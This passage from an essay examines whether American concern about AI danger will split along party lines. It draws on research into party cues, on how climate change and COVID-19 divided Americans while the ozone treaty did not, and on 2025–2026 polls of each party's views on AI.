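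They also criticise the model for being hard to disprove. Its predictions depend on how intense and how familiar the messages are, but neither is exactly defined, so a defender can adjust them to fit almost any result. This is a fair objection to using the model for precise forecasts about AI. The Canadian test doesn't refute the more general claim that people can't follow their leaders' cues until they have heard them.

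Zaller now thinks his original book overstated the influence of leaders. He cites research by Gabriel Lenz, who found that voters adopt their party's position on an issue but then give it little weight when they vote. Some opinions are also hard for leaders to change. Some well-informed voters who cared a lot about abortion changed their party instead of their view. The parties' positions on abortion also came from political groups rather than from consulting experts. Feminists won a place among the groups that choose Democratic candidates, religious conservatives later did the same in the Republican Party, and voters then began to hear opposite cues. Among the best-informed people in one long-running survey, the correlation between party and views on abortion rose from 0.04 in 1982 to 0.36 in 1997.

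If AI follows the same course, the important early voices may be campaigners, donors or churches rather than well-known party leaders. These groups may persuade one party to take up the issue before the other has chosen a position.

### Ten separate worlds

Both parties have reasons to fear AI and reasons to welcome it, so chance might decide which party ends up more afraid. We cannot tell from history, because it happens only once. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) got around this problem by running the same course of events many times with different people.

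They recruited 4,581 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, for two online experiments. In each, they randomly divided the participants among ten "worlds" that had no contact with one another. They asked people in every world about the same 20 statements, chosen because earlier testing showed little existing opinion or party loyalty on them. The topics included robot lawyers, licences for jurors, a ban on cryptocurrencies and the teaching of great books.

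In eight of the ten worlds, the color of a statement showed participants which party's members had so far been more likely to agree with it: blue for Democrats, red for Republicans, and purple for a tie. Each new answer updated the tally for the next person in that world. In the other two worlds the text was always purple, so people answered without knowing what anyone else thought. Their answers showed how much each statement by itself appealed to members of each party.

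In the first experiment, 2,271 people took a survey about possible future controversies. In the two worlds without party information, the parties did not differ significantly on any statement. In the other eight, the average difference between the parties rose from about 10 percentage points to 29 among people who identified strongly with a party, and from 8 to 21 among everyone else.

These divisions were also unpredictable. On 13 of the 20 statements, Democrats were the more favourable party in some worlds and Republicans in others. In one world, most Democrats agreed with a statement about students' character and most Republicans opposed it, but in four other worlds the parties switched sides. For any statement, the chance that the parties had switched sides between any two of the eight worlds was 49%, about the same as a coin flip.

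The first few people to answer had a great deal of influence. The gap between the parties among the first ten people to respond to a statement correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who responded later. The statement's own appeal, measured in the two worlds without party information, correlated at only 0.18 with the outcome. The first ten answers therefore account for about 45% of the variation (the square of the correlation), and the statement's own appeal for about 3%. Elsewhere in the paper, Macy and colleagues give the correlation for own appeal as 0.43. The first ten answers predicted the outcome better on either figure, but by a much smaller margin if 0.43 is correct.

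Unrelated opinions also became linked. In one world, Republican majorities supported great books, obedience and petrol engines, while Democratic majorities supported robot lawyers, licensed jurors and group loyalty. A commentator in that world could probably have explained why each party's views belonged together. But knowing whether two opinions went together in one world was almost no help in predicting whether they did in another.

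The second experiment, with 2,310 people, used the same statements but turned the survey into a game. Before giving their own opinion, participants chose an explanation for their party's position and then tried to predict which party would agree more, for a chance to win $100. The game weakened the influence of earlier answers, which Macy and colleagues had expected it to strengthen. In 38% of predictions, people went against earlier participants' answers. The statement's own appeal now predicted the outcome better than the first ten answers did, with a correlation of 0.69 compared with 0.42.

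Early voices had less influence once people had to think about why a party would hold a view, even in an experiment designed to reveal that influence. Macy and colleagues conclude that a division becomes unpredictable when people's influence on one another is stronger than the appeal of the issue.

Some features of the experiments probably exaggerated that influence. People answered an online survey with nothing at stake, and were asked each time for their opinion "as a Democrat" or "as a Republican", which reminded them of their party. The colours showed which party was ahead but not by how much, so a lead of one person looked the same as a lead of fifty, and early accidents were hard to correct. Macy and colleagues chose this design partly because of an earlier experiment on music, where seeing exact download counts had allowed such accidents to fade.

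Other features probably had the opposite effect. Participants could not talk to one another, so nobody risked a quarrel by disagreeing. The experiments also had no news reports, advertisements or campaigns to repeat a party's position until everyone knew it. Real campaigns might entrench a position that a party first took by chance, or they might overturn it if one side had better arguments or more money. The experiments can show that party positions on a new issue may be arbitrary, but they can't show how often this happens.

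### Cues from real leaders

Experiments that use real politicians' positions come closer to ordinary politics. Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, made use of Donald Trump having supported both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues at different times. According to BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?*, the researchers randomly divided about 1,300 Americans into three groups. One group just answered policy questions. Another first read that Trump had taken the liberal position, such as supporting a minimum wage above $10 an hour, and the third first read that he had taken the conservative one.

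Many people in the survey experiment moved toward whichever position they read that Trump held. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and self-described conservatives were among the most likely to follow him, even when he took the liberal side. So were people who knew little about politics. This seems to contradict Zaller's view that attentive voters respond most to their leaders, but everyone in the experiment read Trump's position in the survey question. In ordinary life, many of the least informed would never have heard it.

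People may be somewhat less likely to follow a party leader on issues they care about. In *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, Barber and Pope (2023) asked 978 people how much they cared about 20 issues, then tested some weeks later how cues from Trump affected their answers. They scored each answer from −1 for opposing a policy to 1 for supporting it. A liberal cue from Trump moved Republicans who did not care at all about an issue 0.32 in the liberal direction, and those who cared very much 0.22. A shift of 0.22 is equivalent to 11 in every 100 people switching from opposing a policy to supporting it. The margins of error for the two groups overlap, so caring may have reduced the cue's effect by less than these figures suggest.

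With a conservative cue, the pattern reversed. Republicans who cared very much about an issue moved by 0.18 in the conservative direction, while those who did not care at all moved by only 0.06. People who care about an issue seem more willing to follow a leader in the direction they already lean. If Republicans usually lean toward leaving business alone, a Republican president who dismisses AI danger should persuade those who care about AI more easily than one who warns of it, though the warning would probably still persuade some of them.

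A survey that names Trump in the question is still artificial, but Rune Slothuus and Martin Bisgaard (2021) studied a real change in party positions. They interviewed the same Danish voters before and after parties reversed their positions on two welfare issues, unemployment benefits and early retirement. Supporters of those parties changed their opinions immediately and substantially, even when the new position contradicted what they had said earlier. This is strong evidence that party cues matter outside experiments, though a party that changes its position also gives reasons, which may have convinced some supporters.

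Other research suggests that voters follow their party less closely when they know what a policy would do. In two experiments that John Bullock reported in 2011, people learned about a policy's content as well as the parties' positions on it. The content affected their opinions at least as much as the parties' positions did. Bullock added that people rarely have even a little information about a policy's content, so his results describe what voters can do more than what they usually do.

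Bullock's finding probably applies better to views on particular AI rules than to belief that AI is dangerous. A voter who reads that a bill would make companies report accidents can judge it by their own values. But most voters have to take someone else's word on whether an AI system could escape human control, and a party cue can influence whose word they take. Better information may therefore do less to weaken party cues on that question.

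### What to expect for AI

None of these experiments tested whether a leader's name changes what people believe about losing control of AI, and opinions about robot lawyers are a poor guide to opinions about a system that nobody can switch off. The size of any such effect is therefore unknown. A suitable test would tell some Republicans that Trump dismisses the danger and others that Hawley is investigating it, then ask both groups about the danger and the rules they would support.

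Evidence from before the parties took clear positions on AI fits the first half of Zaller's model, in which people who follow politics closely agree as long as party leaders do. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares surveys of local officials from 2022 and 2023. Agreement that governments should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The partisan gap halved, from 32 points to 16, although the difference between the two parties' increases was not statistically significant. Local officials follow politics as part of their job, so the model would predict a wider gap if they had been hearing opposing cues from national leaders. But the surveys did not measure what the officials had heard, and the increase in agreement may have had other causes, such as the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

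Voters have since begun to hear from the most prominent people in each party, including Trump and Obama, who both spoke about AI danger in September 2026. Nixon's speech suggests that such cues can change activists' opinions within days, and the Danish case suggests that ordinary supporters can follow quickly. A poll that finds agreement before leaders' positions are widely known is therefore weak evidence that the agreement will last.

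It is harder to predict which party will become more afraid. Macy and colleagues' results suggest that early voices matter most when an issue doesn't inherently appeal strongly to either side. AI danger may be such an issue, since concern about it can suit both people who distrust large companies and people who want to protect tradition and religion. If Hawley's view had become the Republican position before Democrats took up the subject, conservatives might now be the more worried side.

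But AI was no longer a new issue by late 2026. Liberals were already the more worried side in YouGov's polls, so the period when a few early voices could have made conservatives the more worried side may be ending. Disagreement among Republicans, such as between Trump and Hawley, could still slow the division between the parties. Barber and Pope cite an experiment by Alexander Agadjanian in which conflicting messages from within a party weakened the effect of its cues.

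These findings make premise 2 more likely, because a partisan division can arise without a deep difference in values. They also matter for premise 3. An early lead was hard to reverse among Macy and colleagues' participants because they had no leaders who could change course. Real leaders can reverse one, as Nixon and the Danish parties did. If leaders created the division over AI, a president who became convinced of the danger might persuade many supporters much faster than evidence could.

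A president convinced that AI is dangerous might still say nothing. Zaller argues that politicians often follow the opinions they expect voters to hold at the next election, which may differ from what voters tell pollsters today. In 1963 President Kennedy privately told a journalist that the United States had no hope of staying in Vietnam, but that he could not give it up to the Communists and still be re-elected. Similarly, a president could privately accept that an AI system was dangerous but keep it running for fear that voters would punish whoever let China get ahead.

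## Why climate change divided Americans and other dangers did not

People who expect AI danger to become a partisan issue often point to climate change. Democrats and Republicans were about equally worried about it in 1990, but a wide gap opened between them over the next twenty years and has not closed. Yet leaders of both parties supported a treaty to protect the ozone layer, and in most other countries a person's politics are a poor guide to their view of climate change. How much the climate case supports premise 2 therefore depends on what caused the American division and whether those causes also apply to AI.

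### How the gap opened

Few Americans had heard of global warming before the hot summer of 1988. Two years later, Gallup asked people how much they worried about it and five other environmental problems. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change?*, found almost no difference between Democrats, independents and Republicans on any of the six. Guber also combined the answers into a scale from 0 to 18, on which a liberal Democrat scored about 1 point higher than an otherwise similar conservative Republican in 1990. The difference grew to about 2 points in 2000 and 4.5 in 2010.

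Agreement may have been easy in the early years because people knew little about the issue. In 1992, 22% of Americans told Gallup that they did not understand global warming at all, compared with 3% in 2010. The agreement was also fairly new. In AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, Jeffrey Heninger describes a long-running survey in which Democrats of the 1970s were about 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to say the government spent too little on the environment. That gap closed during the 1980s, as support for spending rose faster among Republicans. In 1990, there was good reason to think from the polls that the parties were coming together.

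McCright and Dunlap (2011), in *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views*, followed what happened next through ten Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010. One question asked whether the effects of global warming had already begun. The table gives the share who said they had, with figures for 1998 and 2008 from Guber and for 2026 from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

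| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 46% | 47% | −1 point |
| 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 points |
| 2008 | 76% | 41% | 35 points |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 points |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 points |

Until 2008 the partisan gap grew mostly because more Democrats came to think warming had begun, while the share of Republicans who thought so fell by 6 points in ten years. The Republican share then fell by 12 points in two years and has stayed at about that level since. National averages hid most of this. The share of all Americans who thought warming had begun fell only from 54% in 2001 to 50% in 2010, while the partisan gap almost quadrupled.

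McCright and Dunlap found that changes in age, income, religion and other characteristics could not account for the trend. Republicans and Democrats also moved apart on whether people were causing the warming, how much they worried about it and whether it would threaten their way of life. Liberals and conservatives divided even more sharply than the parties did. The gap between them on whether warming had begun grew from 18 percentage points to 44.

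Education made much less difference to Republicans' views than to Democrats'. Over the decade, 79% of Democrats with a college degree thought warming had begun, compared with 59% of those without one. Among Republicans the figures were 45% and 40%. Republicans who said they understood global warming very well were less likely than other Republicans to think it had begun (37% compared with 44%). Zaller's model predicts this pattern when leaders disagree. But people rated their own understanding, and some of the most confident may have known little.

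In 2001, Gallup found that a narrow majority of Republicans (52%) attributed global warming to human activity, as did 72% of Democrats. By March 2026, the share had fallen to 28% among Republicans and risen to 90% among Democrats. Only 6% of Republicans worried a great deal about climate change, the lowest share Gallup had recorded. A Pew Research Center poll from the same month found a somewhat smaller gap, with 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans saying the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity (Kennedy and Pula, 2026, *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*). Pew's figures are lower for both parties partly because people could also answer that they were not sure or that there was no solid evidence of warming.

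The scientific evidence grew stronger throughout this period, so climate change is a serious warning for anyone who doubts premise 3. It supports premise 4 less clearly. Only 22% of Republicans in the Pew poll thought climate change was harming Americans a great deal or quite a bit, but 54% supported taking part in international efforts against it. Some people evidently support joint action against a danger they think is minor. But that support did not stop President Trump from withdrawing from international climate agreements, perhaps because few Republicans care enough about the issue to punish a president over it.

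### What turned Republicans away

McCright and Dunlap attribute much of the division to an organised campaign. By the early 1990s, environmentalists and climate scientists had persuaded policymakers to take global warming seriously. Conservative foundations and think tanks saw the resulting demands for regulation as a threat to free markets. With support from oil and coal companies, they set out to cast doubt on the science and promoted a few scientists who rejected the mainstream view. American journalists, trying to report both sides, gave those scientists far more attention than their standing in the field justified. After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, their leaders made the same arguments there.

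*Climate Change Denial & Skepticism*, a review of the research, also traces denial to conservative organisations and the energy industry, and describes how it later became part of some people's political, racial and religious identities. But the timing of their campaign does not closely match the polls. In 1998, after the campaign had run for most of a decade, Republicans were still as likely as Democrats to say that warming had begun. Many fossil fuel companies stopped attacking the science around then, though ExxonMobil did not. The steepest fall in Republican belief came ten years later. A campaign can take years to work, and a gap between the parties over environmental spending did open in the 1990s, but industry money alone does not explain why opinion moved when it did.

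Another explanation is that conservatives disliked the remedies. Cutting emissions meant regulating businesses, restricting what people could do with their property and perhaps accepting a binding international treaty. In a small experiment that the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay published in 2014, 55% of Republicans accepted a scientific statement about rising temperatures after reading about a free-market remedy, compared with 22% after reading about government regulation. The statement was the same in both cases, so people seem to have judged the problem partly by its expected solution.

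Heninger's main objection to explanations of this kind is that Republicans already favoured small government in the 1980s, when their support for environmental spending was rising. A defender could reply that nobody was asking Americans to give up much for the climate in the 1980s, whereas the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 would have required the United States to cut its emissions. If the defender is right, agreement about a danger is least reliable before anyone has proposed an expensive remedy, and that would apply to most polls on AI danger so far.

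Cues from politicians explain the timing better. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compared two scientific conclusions that many American conservatives reject. Conservatives who followed the news closely were more likely than others to doubt climate change, but no more likely to doubt evolution. Doubts about climate change therefore seem to depend mostly on hearing politicians, which suggests that conservative values alone would not have produced them. Doubts about evolution evidently do not depend on hearing politicians, perhaps because they come from religion.

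Republicans may have been reacting to Democrats as much as following their own leaders. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, combined nearly 200 polls into a quarterly measure of climate scepticism from 2001 to 2014, and used software to track how often news stories carried messages from each party's politicians. Changes in scepticism, including among Republicans, were associated with messages from politicians, especially Democratic ones. They then ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans, and concluded that hearing Democrats warn about climate change had made Republicans more sceptical. Guber had suspected that Al Gore, the former Democratic vice president, had a similar effect. His 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth* brought climate change to a huge audience, but may also have led Republicans to see it as a Democratic issue.

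This backlash is hard to separate from everything else that happened at the same time. Democrats talk most about climate change when they are trying to pass laws, which is also when opponents spend the most and voters hear the most about costs. Between 2008 and 2010, a Democratic president took office, the House of Representatives passed a bill to limit emissions, the economy was in recession, and someone leaked emails that critics used to accuse climate scientists of manipulating data. Republican leaders also changed their message. In 2008, their presidential candidate, John McCain, supported limits on emissions, and Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House, appeared with the Democratic Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, in an advertisement calling for action. Gingrich later called the advertisement a mistake. Merkley and Stecula's experiment helps with this problem because it varied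 only the messages, but it could not reproduce years of news.

Heninger puts more of the responsibility on environmentalists. According to his summary, *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, climate scientists and campaigners sought alliances with Democratic politicians in the 1980s and early 1990s but neglected Republicans who were still willing to listen. This neglect and several badly designed attempts at legislation gave fossil fuel companies the chance to ally with Republicans. If he is right, people warning about AI could avoid the same outcome by working with both parties from the start.

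*A Review of "Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?"* finds critical flaws in the full report and says the reviewer would not have accepted it for an academic conference. Nobody can observe what would have happened if environmentalists had courted Republicans harder, and oil companies, which had a great deal to lose, would still have looked for allies. Heninger has good evidence that the division was not inevitable, but much weaker evidence that campaigners could have prevented it.

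The causes probably reinforced one another. Industry and think tanks supplied arguments that Republican politicians already had ideological reasons to like, and the prominence of Democrats such as Gore made those arguments easier for Republican voters to believe. We cannot tell from the research how much each cause contributed, but it suggests that warnings from famous partisans risk making the other party's voters less worried. Barack Obama's remarks about AI danger in September 2026 may have had this effect on some of the Republicans who heard about them.

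### Conservatives in other countries

If conservative values naturally led people to doubt climate science, conservatives would doubt it in most countries. Psychologists tested this in the spring of 2016 by surveying 5,323 people in 25 countries and territories. They asked about the causes of climate change and measured political outlook in several ways, including where people placed themselves on a left-right scale.

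In the United States, the correlation between being on the right and doubting that humans cause climate change was 0.44, the highest of the 25 places studied. The average for the other 24 was 0.09. Left-right ideology therefore accounted for about 19% of the variation in Americans' scepticism, while the average correlation elsewhere corresponds to less than 1%. The correlation was 0.30 in Australia, 0.16 in Canada and 0.08 in Britain, and practically zero in France, Germany and South Korea. Across all the researchers' measures of outlook, about three quarters of the relationships tested in individual countries were too weak to distinguish from chance.

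Each country's sample contained only about 160 people after the researchers removed those who failed an attention check. A correlation from a sample that size has a margin of error of about 0.16, so the survey could easily miss a modest relationship in any one country. The average across the 24 countries is much more reliable. Other research has found that European conservatives are somewhat more sceptical about climate change than other Europeans, but the gap is much smaller than in the United States.

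A 2021 Pew survey of 17 advanced economies, which Heninger cites, also supports this. Pew asked people whether they would change how they lived and worked to reduce the effects of climate change. Left and right did not differ significantly in seven of these economies, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, and the American gap was almost twice as large as any other. General political hostility does not explain the pattern. South Koreans, for example, see very strong conflict between supporters of different parties but hardly divide over the environment.

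The 2016 survey also found that ideology was more closely related to scepticism in countries with higher carbon emissions per person. That fits the theory that industries with a lot to lose encourage doubt, although people in those countries also have more to give up. If the same is true of AI, the sharpest divisions should appear in the countries with the richest AI companies. The governments of those countries could also do the most to restrain a dangerous system.

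### COVID-19 in the United States and Canada

Climate change does its damage slowly, and people can go years without noticing it. But the COVID-19 pandemic gives little reason to think that party would matter less if a danger were immediate and deadly.

The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020. Less than two weeks later, the political scientists Shana Gadarian, Sara Goodman and Thomas Pepinsky surveyed 3,000 Americans and found that Republicans were already less worried than Democrats and less likely to say they were following official health advice. Anton Gollwitzer and colleagues found a similar difference in behaviour, using location data from about 15 million smartphones a day. From March to May, people in counties that voted for Donald Trump in 2016 practised 14% less physical distancing than people in counties that voted for Hillary Clinton. Differences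 in population density, income and the number of local cases did not explain the gap.

National leaders had disagreed from the beginning. Trump repeatedly played down the virus, and at a rally in late February he called Democrats' criticism of his response their "new hoax". Democratic politicians mostly stressed the danger.

Canada faced the same virus at the same time and asked people to stay at home in much the same way. Eric Merkley and a different group of colleagues examined public statements by members of parliament in the first months of the pandemic and found no member of any party who played down the danger. They also found that people in towns that voted Conservative searched online for information about the virus about as much as people in similar towns that did not, and that supporters of all the main parties agreed on the need for strict social distancing.

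Comparing Canada with the United States does not prove that leaders made the difference, because the countries differ in other ways. Canadians may trust their government more, and Canada's right is less hostile to public health care. But Canadian parties do not always agree, and have fought bitterly over carbon taxes. The most obvious difference in March 2020 was that no important Canadian politician gave voters a reason to doubt the danger of COVID-19.

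Agreement in Canada weakened as the remedies became more demanding. In the 2021 election a small party that opposed vaccine mandates won about 5% of the vote, three times its previous share. Early in 2022 truck drivers and other protesters occupied the centre of Ottawa for weeks to oppose the mandates, and several Conservative politicians supported them. By then the dispute was mostly about what governments could require of people, rather than whether the virus was dangerous.

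The American case also casts doubt on whether a leader can easily reverse a division. Trump's government had paid to develop the vaccines quickly, and he could fairly claim credit for them. Yet by the autumn of 2021, about nine in ten Democrats but only about six in ten Republicans had received a dose. When Trump recommended vaccination at a rally in Alabama that August, part of the crowd booed. Nixon changed his supporters' minds about price controls overnight, but by 2021 many Republicans had spent more than a year hearing that precautions against COVID-19 were for Democrats. A president who came to see AI as dangerous might therefore persuade supporters much more easily in the first year of a dispute than in the third.

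### How governments agreed on the ozone layer

The ozone layer shields life from ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy this layer. As with climate change, scientists were warning of a global danger that nobody could see directly, and the remedy was to regulate a profitable industry through a treaty.

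Manufacturers called the science speculative. In 1976 a report from the National Academy of Sciences supported the warning, and two years later the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, even though much was still uncertain. Manufacturers formed a lobby group in 1980 to oppose further rules. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring, and satellite maps soon showed the public the "hole".

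Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs. Some members of Ronald Reagan's administration had opposed strict limits. Reporters learned that the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, had suggested relying on hats and sunglasses instead, and the idea became a national joke. Reagan overruled the opponents, and the Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to 0. Every member state of the United Nations eventually joined.

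Cost is probably the main reason ozone did not divide Americans as climate change did. CFCs were a small part of the economy, and chemical companies could make substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The industry then began to support international limits, which would also bind its foreign competitors. A ban would cost most voters little, and it would help prevent skin cancer, which they already feared.

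It also helped that a conservative president accepted the treaty, as did Margaret Thatcher, Britain's Conservative prime minister, who had trained as a chemist. Conservatives who disliked environmental regulation heard their own leaders defend this one. But leaders may have agreed easily because the remedy was cheap, so the case does not show that they would have acted if it had cost as much as giving up coal and oil.

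The treaty also gave governments that were not very worried about ozone reasons to join. Members could not trade CFCs with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 richer members paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes. This counts against premise 4, at least when a few countries care enough to pay the others.

### Which cases AI resembles

The table compares the four cases on six conditions that might explain why some divided people and others did not. The last column gives a judgment of where AI stood in 2026.

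| Condition | Climate, US (divided) | COVID-19, US (divided) | COVID-19, Canada (mostly undivided at first) | Ozone (undivided) | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the alarm | Scientists, then leading Democrats | Health officials and Democrats | Health officials and all main parties | Scientists | More like the undivided cases |
| Leaders who dismissed it | Many Republicans | The president | Almost none | A few officials | More like the divided cases |
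| Cost of the remedy | High | High | High | Low | More like the divided cases |
| Ideological colour of the remedy | Regulation and treaties | Limits on business and movement | Limits on business and movement | Regulation of one industry | Mixed |
| Visibility of the harm | Low for decades | High | High | Moderate | More like climate change |
| Organised opponents | Strong and lasting | Some | Few at first | Strong until about 1986 | More like the divided cases |

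The most hopeful difference between AI and climate change seems to be who raised the alarm. The people warning about AI in 2026 included AI researchers, the heads of AI companies, Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Democrats such as Obama. No politician was as closely associated with AI danger as Gore was with climate change. This could change quickly if one party made the issue central to a presidential campaign.

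Slowing or stopping the most advanced AI would require major sacrifices, as cutting emissions does, because investors and governments expect the technology to bring large profits and military advantages. It would also require regulation and probably a treaty, which conservatives tend to dislike. But a Republican can support restraints on AI for conservative reasons, such as protecting children, religion or national security. There were fewer conservative arguments for carbon taxes.

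Loss of control over AI is hard to picture because no such catastrophe has happened. Smaller failures might serve as warnings, as the ozone hole did, but only if people agree on what those failures mean. Investors who object to strict rules have already organised and are funding candidates who share their view. But AI companies, unlike the oil industry in the 1990s, disagree in public about how dangerous their product is.

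AI resembles the divided cases on more conditions than the undivided ones, but the conditions do not matter equally. COVID-19 was just as visible and just as costly to fight in both countries, so visibility and cost cannot explain why only Americans divided over it immediately. Of the six conditions, only the conduct of leaders clearly separates both divided cases from both undivided ones. In the climate and American COVID-19 cases, prominent leaders of one party told their voters not to worry. In 2026 Trump was saying the same about AI, but other Republicans were warning of the danger. With only four cases, this pattern is more a reason to watch what Republican leaders do next than a basis for a forecast.

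### How AI differs from climate change

Some differences make agreement on AI more likely than agreement on the climate. Billions of people burn fuel, and any serious cut in emissions affects how they travel and heat their homes. Kennedy and Pula found that half of Americans who think climate change is causing at least some harm considered it extremely or very likely that dealing with it would take major changes to everyday life. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI, so governments could restrain it without asking most voters to change how they live. In this respect AI is closer to CFCs, since DuPont alone made about a quarter of them. But CFCs had substitutes, and nobody has offered companies a safer product that would do everything they hope advanced AI will do.

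Experts also agree much less about AI. Almost all climate scientists think humans are warming the planet, so a person who doubts it has to explain why the scientists are wrong. AI researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and how soon it could come, so a politician who dismisses the danger can quote some of them. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, sees many similarities between the two, including the fear of a point of no return, but regards our poorer understanding of AI's effects as the most striking difference. Expert disagreement could hinder or help political agreement about the danger. It makes doubt more respectable but also a weaker sign of party loyalty, because someone can be sceptical without rejecting science.

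The most worrying difference between climate change and AI is how much time governments may have to act. American opinion on climate change took about twenty years to divide and has stayed divided for another sixteen. The planet has warmed throughout, but governments that accept the danger late can still prevent some of the harm. They may not have that chance if they recognise a dangerous AI system too late. In that case, even a division as short as the first year of the pandemic could make premise 3 true.

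AI could also become entangled in the climate dispute, because the data centres that run it use a great deal of electricity and water. UPI (2026) reports a Gallup poll in which 46% of Americans worried a great deal about the environmental impact of AI data centres, slightly more than the 44% who worried that much about climate change. So far this concern has divided the parties much less than climate change has. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago, compares concern about the environmental impact of several industries. Democrats were more concerned than Republicans about every industry, but the gap was smallest for AI, at 13 points. Campaigners who object to a data centre because it will raise local electricity bills or use up local water may keep Republicans on their side. If they object mainly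 because it contributes to global warming, they will be appealing to a concern that worries only 6% of Republicans a great deal. People who hear them may also start to think of AI danger as part of the climate campaign.

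## What American polls show about AI danger, party by party

Conservatives used to be slightly more worried about AI than liberals. Dan Kahan reported this in 2017 but called AI a "wild card" and saw no need to worry about it yet, according to Axios' *Could robots make us even more polarized?* Hans Noel, a political scientist at Georgetown University, told the same reporter that new issues usually either get drawn into partisan or ideological debates or excite no one. Both found it hard to predict which side would end up more afraid.

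By the autumn of 2026, Democrats were more worried than Republicans on most measures, though the size of the gap depended heavily on what pollsters asked.

### How the parties came to be equally concerned

Every year since 2021, the nonpartisan Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* reports that in 2021 and 2023 Republicans were about 15 percentage points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned. In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults and found almost no gap, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats mainly concerned. These figures count independents who lean toward a party as members of it.

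Tech Brew called this a rare consensus, but the parties seem to have reached it by moving in opposite directions. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52% of all adults were mainly concerned in 2023 and 50% in 2025. Because the average changed so little while a 15-point gap between the parties closed, Republicans very likely became less concerned as Democrats became more so. If the parties were the same size and made up the whole population, concern would have fallen from about 60% to 50% among Republicans and risen from about 45% to 51% among Democrats. The two trends may just have crossed in June 2025, without either party settling at that level.

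Pew repeated the question in June 2026 with 3,488 adults and found 52% mainly concerned, but its report compared age groups instead of parties. We need other questions to tell whether the parties have moved apart since their levels of concern matched.

### Trust in companies and the government

Republicans and Democrats have reversed positions on two other Pew questions about confidence. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares a survey from 17 to 23 February 2026 with one from 2024. The table gives the share of each party with little or no confidence in the government and in companies.

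| Little or no confidence in | Democrats, 2024 | Republicans, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 | Republicans, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 54% | 70% | 74% | 61% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 60% | 65% | 53% |

The change in views of the government probably has little to do with AI. Joe Biden was president in 2024 and Donald Trump in 2026, and people tend to trust a government run by their own party. The reversal seems to have been quick. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats said in response to a differently worded Pew question that they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively.

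Views of AI companies are harder to explain this way, because the companies did not change hands. Axios and the Harris Poll found a similar shift in their yearly ranking of company reputations, published in May 2026. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Axios suggested that Trump's embrace of the industry might be reassuring some Republicans.

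Anthropic, another leading AI company, had a gap of only 1 point. Earlier in the year, it had quarrelled with the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. That quarrel may have cancelled out the goodwill that other AI companies were gaining among Republicans. If so, people were judging the companies partly by their relations with the president. Republicans and Democrats might then respond more similarly to a warning from Anthropic than to one from OpenAI, though people who like a company's products may not believe what it says about danger. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of 30 September 2026, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

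### Risk, pace and regulation

Polls about AI risk differ widely on how far apart the parties are. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 how risky they thought AI would be for society, with five possible answers. The University of Wisconsin-Madison published the results in mid-2026. About 85% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans thought AI would be at least somewhat risky, and 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans chose one of the two strongest answers.

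The Economist and YouGov polled Americans from 18 to 21 September 2026, soon after Trump and Obama had spoken publicly about AI danger. In that poll, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans said the risks of AI were very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). Independents were closer to Democrats than to Republicans, so it may be more accurate to describe Republicans as unusually calm than Democrats as unusually alarmed.

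The next week, from 24 to 28 September, the Associated Press and NORC interviewed 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought it was too fast. AP-NORC (2026) gives margins of error of ±4.3 points for Democrats and ±4.7 for Republicans. The margin for the 22-point gap between them is the square root of the sum of the squares of those two margins, about ±6.4 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 16 to 28 points. Most party gaps in polls of this size are at least as uncertain.

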